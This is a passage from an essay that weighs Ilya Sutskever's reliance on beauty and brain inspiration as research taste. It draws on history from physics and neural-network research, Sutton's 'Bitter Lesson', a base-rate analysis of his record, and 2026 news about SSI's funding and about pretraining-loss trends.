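With 10,000 examples, that is 6 percentage points for a 100-bit rule and 19 for a 1,000-bit rule. Symmetry helps by making models simpler. A cat can appear anywhere in a photograph, so a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. Fully connecting a 100-by-100 image to a layer of the same size takes 100 million connection strengths, but only 25 are needed if every unit shares one five-by-five filter.

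The theorem supports Sutskever less than it seems to. It assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and Bloem-Reddy stresses that the guarantee disappears when they don't. It also concerns the simplicity of the trained model, whereas Sutskever looks for simplicity in the idea, and a simple idea can produce a complex model. The design of GPT-3 fits on a few pages, but the trained network has 175 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the formula guarantees nothing, because the error it allows is above 100%.

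Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever gave his own reason for valuing simplicity. He told Patel that complex things can be very useful, but simple things are useful in a wider range of situations. He said that human emotions are simple, so they still serve people well in a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. He gave hunger as an exception, because it guides people badly where food is abundant.

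The philosopher James McAllister has a different explanation of why beauty might predict success. In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), he argues that scientists come to find a property beautiful because theories with that property have succeeded, a process he calls the aesthetic induction. Astronomers had succeeded with circles for centuries, so many disliked Kepler's ellipses, and Galileo never adopted them. McAllister sees the same process in architecture, where builders first used iron in shapes that suited older materials and only later found shapes that suited iron.

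If McAllister is right, Sutskever's view of taste is closer to the feedback-driven view than it looks. His sense of beauty would be a summary of past results, and someone who held a belief against a failed experiment would be weighing many past experiments against one new one. That is often sensible. But this sense of beauty is only as reliable as the results that formed it, and it misleads people when a field changes, as Sutskever thinks his is changing now. He can reply that he formed his taste mostly in the earlier age of research, which he expects the coming years to resemble. Still, the successes of that period came from training on large amounts of data, and he is now looking for a way to learn from much less.

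The store may also hold things other than results. Bloem-Reddy notes that repeated exposure makes something easier to process and therefore more pleasing. A researcher who reads about transformers every day may come to find them beautiful because they are familiar, in which case the researcher's sense of beauty would partly reflect how popular an idea is.

### What happened in physics

Physicists have relied on beauty for longer, and Paul Dirac made almost the same argument as Sutskever in *Scientific American* in 1963. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, whose first wave equation agreed with relativity but gave slightly wrong results for hydrogen, so he held it back and published a cruder version. Dirac concluded that a researcher with a beautiful equation shouldn't be too discouraged if it disagrees with experiment, because the calculation may be missing some minor feature.

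The example supports Dirac's view less than he suggested. The missing feature was the electron's spin, which Schrödinger's first equation could not include because it describes particles without spin. In 1928 Dirac himself found a different equation that described the electron and led to the prediction of antimatter. "Something like this" did work, but the experimental results had correctly shown that the version Schrödinger tested was wrong for the electron.

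Dirac's sense of beauty served him very well in 1928, but it later kept him from accepting one of the most accurate theories in science. He thought the standard way of removing infinities from the quantum theory of light and electrons was ugly, and he rejected it until his death in 1984. The theory's prediction for the electron's magnetism agrees with measurement to more than ten digits.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes the same charge against her whole profession in *Lost in Math* (2018). One of her main targets is "naturalness", the expectation that a theory should not depend on very large numbers that happen to cancel almost exactly. Because of it, many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find partner particles that would make the mass of the Higgs boson natural. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but none of the partners. Defenders answer that theorists in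 this area had little data and had to choose somehow. This is a fair explanation of why they used beauty, but it doesn't show that beauty is reliable.

Machine-learning researchers are better placed, because most of their experiments take hours or weeks, so an attractive mistake needn't last for decades. Bloem-Reddy says beauty can help an individual decide what to pursue but should not be the main justification for a theory, least of all for the continued work of large groups. That distinction would suit both fields. Sutskever goes further than Bloem-Reddy would allow when he lets beauty raise a researcher's confidence.

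### Borrowing from the brain

Likeness to the brain has a longer record in AI, and the record is mixed even for Sutskever's best example, the artificial neuron. The idea was fruitful, but Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who proposed it in 1943, picked out the wrong feature of real neurons as fundamental. They thought the important thing was that neurons either fire or don't, like statements that are either true or false. Researchers later dropped this feature because backpropagation needs outputs that change gradually.

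Convolutional networks are the clearest success. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge in one place, and others that still respond when the edge shifts slightly. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in the neocognitron, a network he trained with a local learning rule. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation in 1989, and AlexNet descends from theirs. Convolutional networks save parameters by applying the same filter across the whole image, but this sharing has no known counterpart in the brain, where one connection can't copy its strength from another. Convolution also lost part of its advantage in 2020, when Google researchers showed that a transformer could match the best convolutional networks if it first trained on hundreds of millions of images.

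Local learning rules have done worse. They helped revive deep learning in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues used one to prepare a deep network layer by layer, but AlexNet did without that step six years later. When Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested several biologically plausible alternatives to backpropagation in 2018, the methods worked on small images but performed far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. The data have therefore long contradicted the belief behind Sutskever's wish for "some local learning rule". That belief may still prove right, but it doesn't count as a success yet.

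Spiking networks resemble the brain more closely than ordinary neural networks do, because their units communicate in brief pulses. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million spiking neurons and ran on less than a tenth of a watt. Spiking saves energy, but none of the leading language models uses it.

Those models use the transformer, which owes little to neuroscience. Its designers borrowed the word "attention" from psychology, but a main reason for their design was speed. Earlier language networks read one word after another, as people do, while the transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors. In this respect, the field advanced by making its networks less like the brain. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues nevertheless reported in 2021 that transformers predict people's brain activity during reading better than other language models do. That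 could be called correct inspiration, but the resemblance was found only after the transformer had been designed.

### Recognising correct inspiration in advance

If "correct" inspiration just means inspiration that worked, it can't justify confidence before the results are in. Sutskever needs a test that a researcher can apply beforehand. One test from biology is whether very different clever animals share a feature, since shared features are more likely to be fundamental. Neurons pass easily because all these animals have them. Folds in the brain don't pass, because crows have smooth brains and still make tools, and marmoset brains have almost no folds either. A researcher could therefore have dismissed the folds without building anything.

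Spikes and local learning also pass this test, so it helps to ask whether a feature solves a problem that computers don't have. Spikes carry signals reliably along long, leaky fibres. Local learning suits an organ that has no obvious way to send detailed error signals back to every connection. A computer can do both jobs by other means, so an engineer has less reason to copy either feature.

These two questions sort the famous cases well, but questions that do so are easy to find once the answers are known. Sleep is a harder case. Nearly every animal with a brain sleeps, and sleep helps people retain what they have learned, which is roughly what today's models fail to do after training. But sleep may also do chemical maintenance that a computer doesn't need. Neither question gives a clear answer on whether AI needs something like sleep, so a researcher would have to try it.

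### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against modelling AI on people is "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then stalled. Search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power, eventually performed far better. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should build in only methods that let a system discover those contents for itself.

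This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Sutskever. Learning from experience and distributed representation are general methods, and neither builds knowledge of chess or grammar into a network. The principle he suspects underlies human learning would be general too. His doubts about another hundredfold increase in scale don't conflict with the essay either, because Sutton recommends methods that improve with computing power, and the current recipe is only one of them. Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models.

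Sutskever's views still conflict with Sutton's in two ways. First, Sutskever suggested that evolution hard-coded how emotions shape the human value function, and that this may matter for being effective in the world. An engineer who built such emotions into a machine would be doing what Sutton advises against. Second, Sutton blames many of the failures on researchers who wanted systems to work the way they thought their own minds worked. Sutskever also starts by thinking about how people are, and he relies on doing so correctly, but every researcher in Sutton's examples could have claimed to do that too.

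### Sutskever's record and the people nobody interviews

Sutskever's best evidence for his taste is his own career. Besides AlexNet and GPT-3, he co-wrote the 2014 paper on sequence-to-sequence learning, which showed that one neural network could read a sentence and another could write its translation. He also contributed to the research behind OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. This evidence has a selection problem, because people asked him about taste because of these successes and are unlikely to ask a researcher who held an equally firm belief for ten years and was wrong.

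Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 researchers each make five bold bets. Ten of them have real taste and win each bet with probability 0.6, while the others win with probability 0.2. About three of the ten will win at least four bets, but so will about seven of the other 990. A record that good therefore raises the chance that a researcher has real taste from one in a hundred to roughly one in three. This is strong evidence of taste, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

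Sutskever's successes are also not independent. AlexNet, sequence-to-sequence learning and GPT-3 all rest on the bet that a large network trained on a lot of data will do surprisingly well. Being right once made the later successes more likely and brought him better colleagues and bigger computers. But he made that bet when many researchers thought it foolish, and it concerned the field's most important question.

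One of his misses was self-play, in which agents improve by competing with one another. It had appealed to him because it needs computing power but no data. He told Patel that self-play, at least as researchers used to do it, is too narrow and mainly develops skills such as negotiation and strategy. He added that researchers now use related methods, such as debate between models.

Hinton, whose taste resembles Sutskever's, has a similar record. He defended neural networks through decades of neglect and was right. He also believed for years that convolutional networks discard too much information about position, partly because people don't seem to perceive shapes that way. In 2017 he and two colleagues published an alternative called capsules, which did very well on handwritten digits but never replaced convolutional networks on large photographs. The neuroscientist Henry Markram made a bolder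 claim in 2009, that scientists could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. The European project he helped to launch ended in 2023 without producing one.

### Fifty ideas

Patel told Sutskever that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that people built on it because it kept working as they used more computing power. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which was brittle without the computing power of its rivals.

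Sutskever's answer was mainly about SSI's budget. He said his rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and product features, so the gap in research money is smaller than it looks. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said larger companies divide their computing among many projects. He also pointed out that AlexNet and the transformer were built with few processors. The transformer used at most 64 in 2017, which he guessed equal about two of today's.

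By that count, SSI would have ample resources to test all 50 ideas at the transformer's original scale. But the count leaves out the resources used on failed ideas and on the later work that showed how far the transformer could go. It also doesn't answer Patel's question of how to tell a brittle idea from a robust one when both look good in a small test.

Sutskever's two examples don't support holding a belief against the data, either. AlexNet's error rate in the ImageNet contest was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. The transformer beat the best earlier translation systems after three and a half days of training on eight processors. In both cases, experiments quickly and clearly supported the idea. His example of the 1990s suits him better, because people then had good ideas but computers so small that their demonstrations convinced nobody. Those researchers needed conviction, but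 their data were inconclusive rather than against them.

### SSI since the interview

SSI is now the main test of Sutskever's taste. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, he has said that its research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". So the research relies directly on correct inspiration from the brain.

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026), whose chips train most large AI models, announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply hardware to increase SSI's computing power tenfold. It did not disclose the sum, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report of $5 billion. With earlier rounds of $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, that would bring SSI's funding to about $8 billion. SSI announced that its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

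NVIDIA invested after seeing research that SSI shows to almost nobody, which is some evidence in Sutskever's favour, but it is weak evidence because NVIDIA also gains a customer. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that SSI would probably repay the investment by buying processors.

That article appeared on 26 August, after Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, had said the company would launch its first model within days. The model was rumoured to update its own connections as it reads, so that it keeps learning after training. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), published in the autumn, lowered its estimate of the chance of any release or announcement in 2026 from 38% to 8%, and put the chance that SSI shows nothing before the end of 2028 at 42%. By early December SSI had still released no model, product or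 paper. This is weak evidence about whether the idea works, because the company planned from the start to work without releasing products. But without results, outsiders can't count SSI as a success for Sutskever's taste.

### The forecast that current methods will peter out

Sutskever made one forecast that outsiders can begin to check. He told Patel that what people are doing now "will go some distance and then peter out". He said these systems would continue to improve but would not come to learn as well as a person. He expected systems that could do so in 5 to 20 years. He gave no date for the slowdown and thought that companies could earn enormous revenues even then.

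In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss", the evaluation organisation METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

Progress in pre-training has therefore sped up, even though Sutskever expected this stage to run short of data. Anyone who took his remark as a reason to abandon pre-training at the end of 2025 would have made a serious mistake.

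The same figures fit his other claim, that new ideas now matter most. Under the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by only about a tenth, and each further reduction of the same size takes more computing than the last. Scaling up the same method should therefore have slowed progress. OpenAI most likely achieved the sevenfold acceleration by finding a better recipe. Sutskever had allowed for this when he told Patel that one response to limited data would be "some kind of souped-up pre-training". But a forecast that current methods will fade unless someone improves them is hard to get wrong, and the improvement came from a large company working on the established approach, not from a small one with a different picture of the brain.

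OpenAI also thinks AI could conceivably bring a great many further advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If it does, Sutskever's complaint that there are more companies than ideas will be out of date, and the shortage will be of judgment and computing power to sort through the ideas.

Neither result settles his deeper claim, that models generalise much worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to a student who practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well and has the better career. A model that predicts code better might still generalise like the first student. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* provides some evidence for his claim, though it is weak. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that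 allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.
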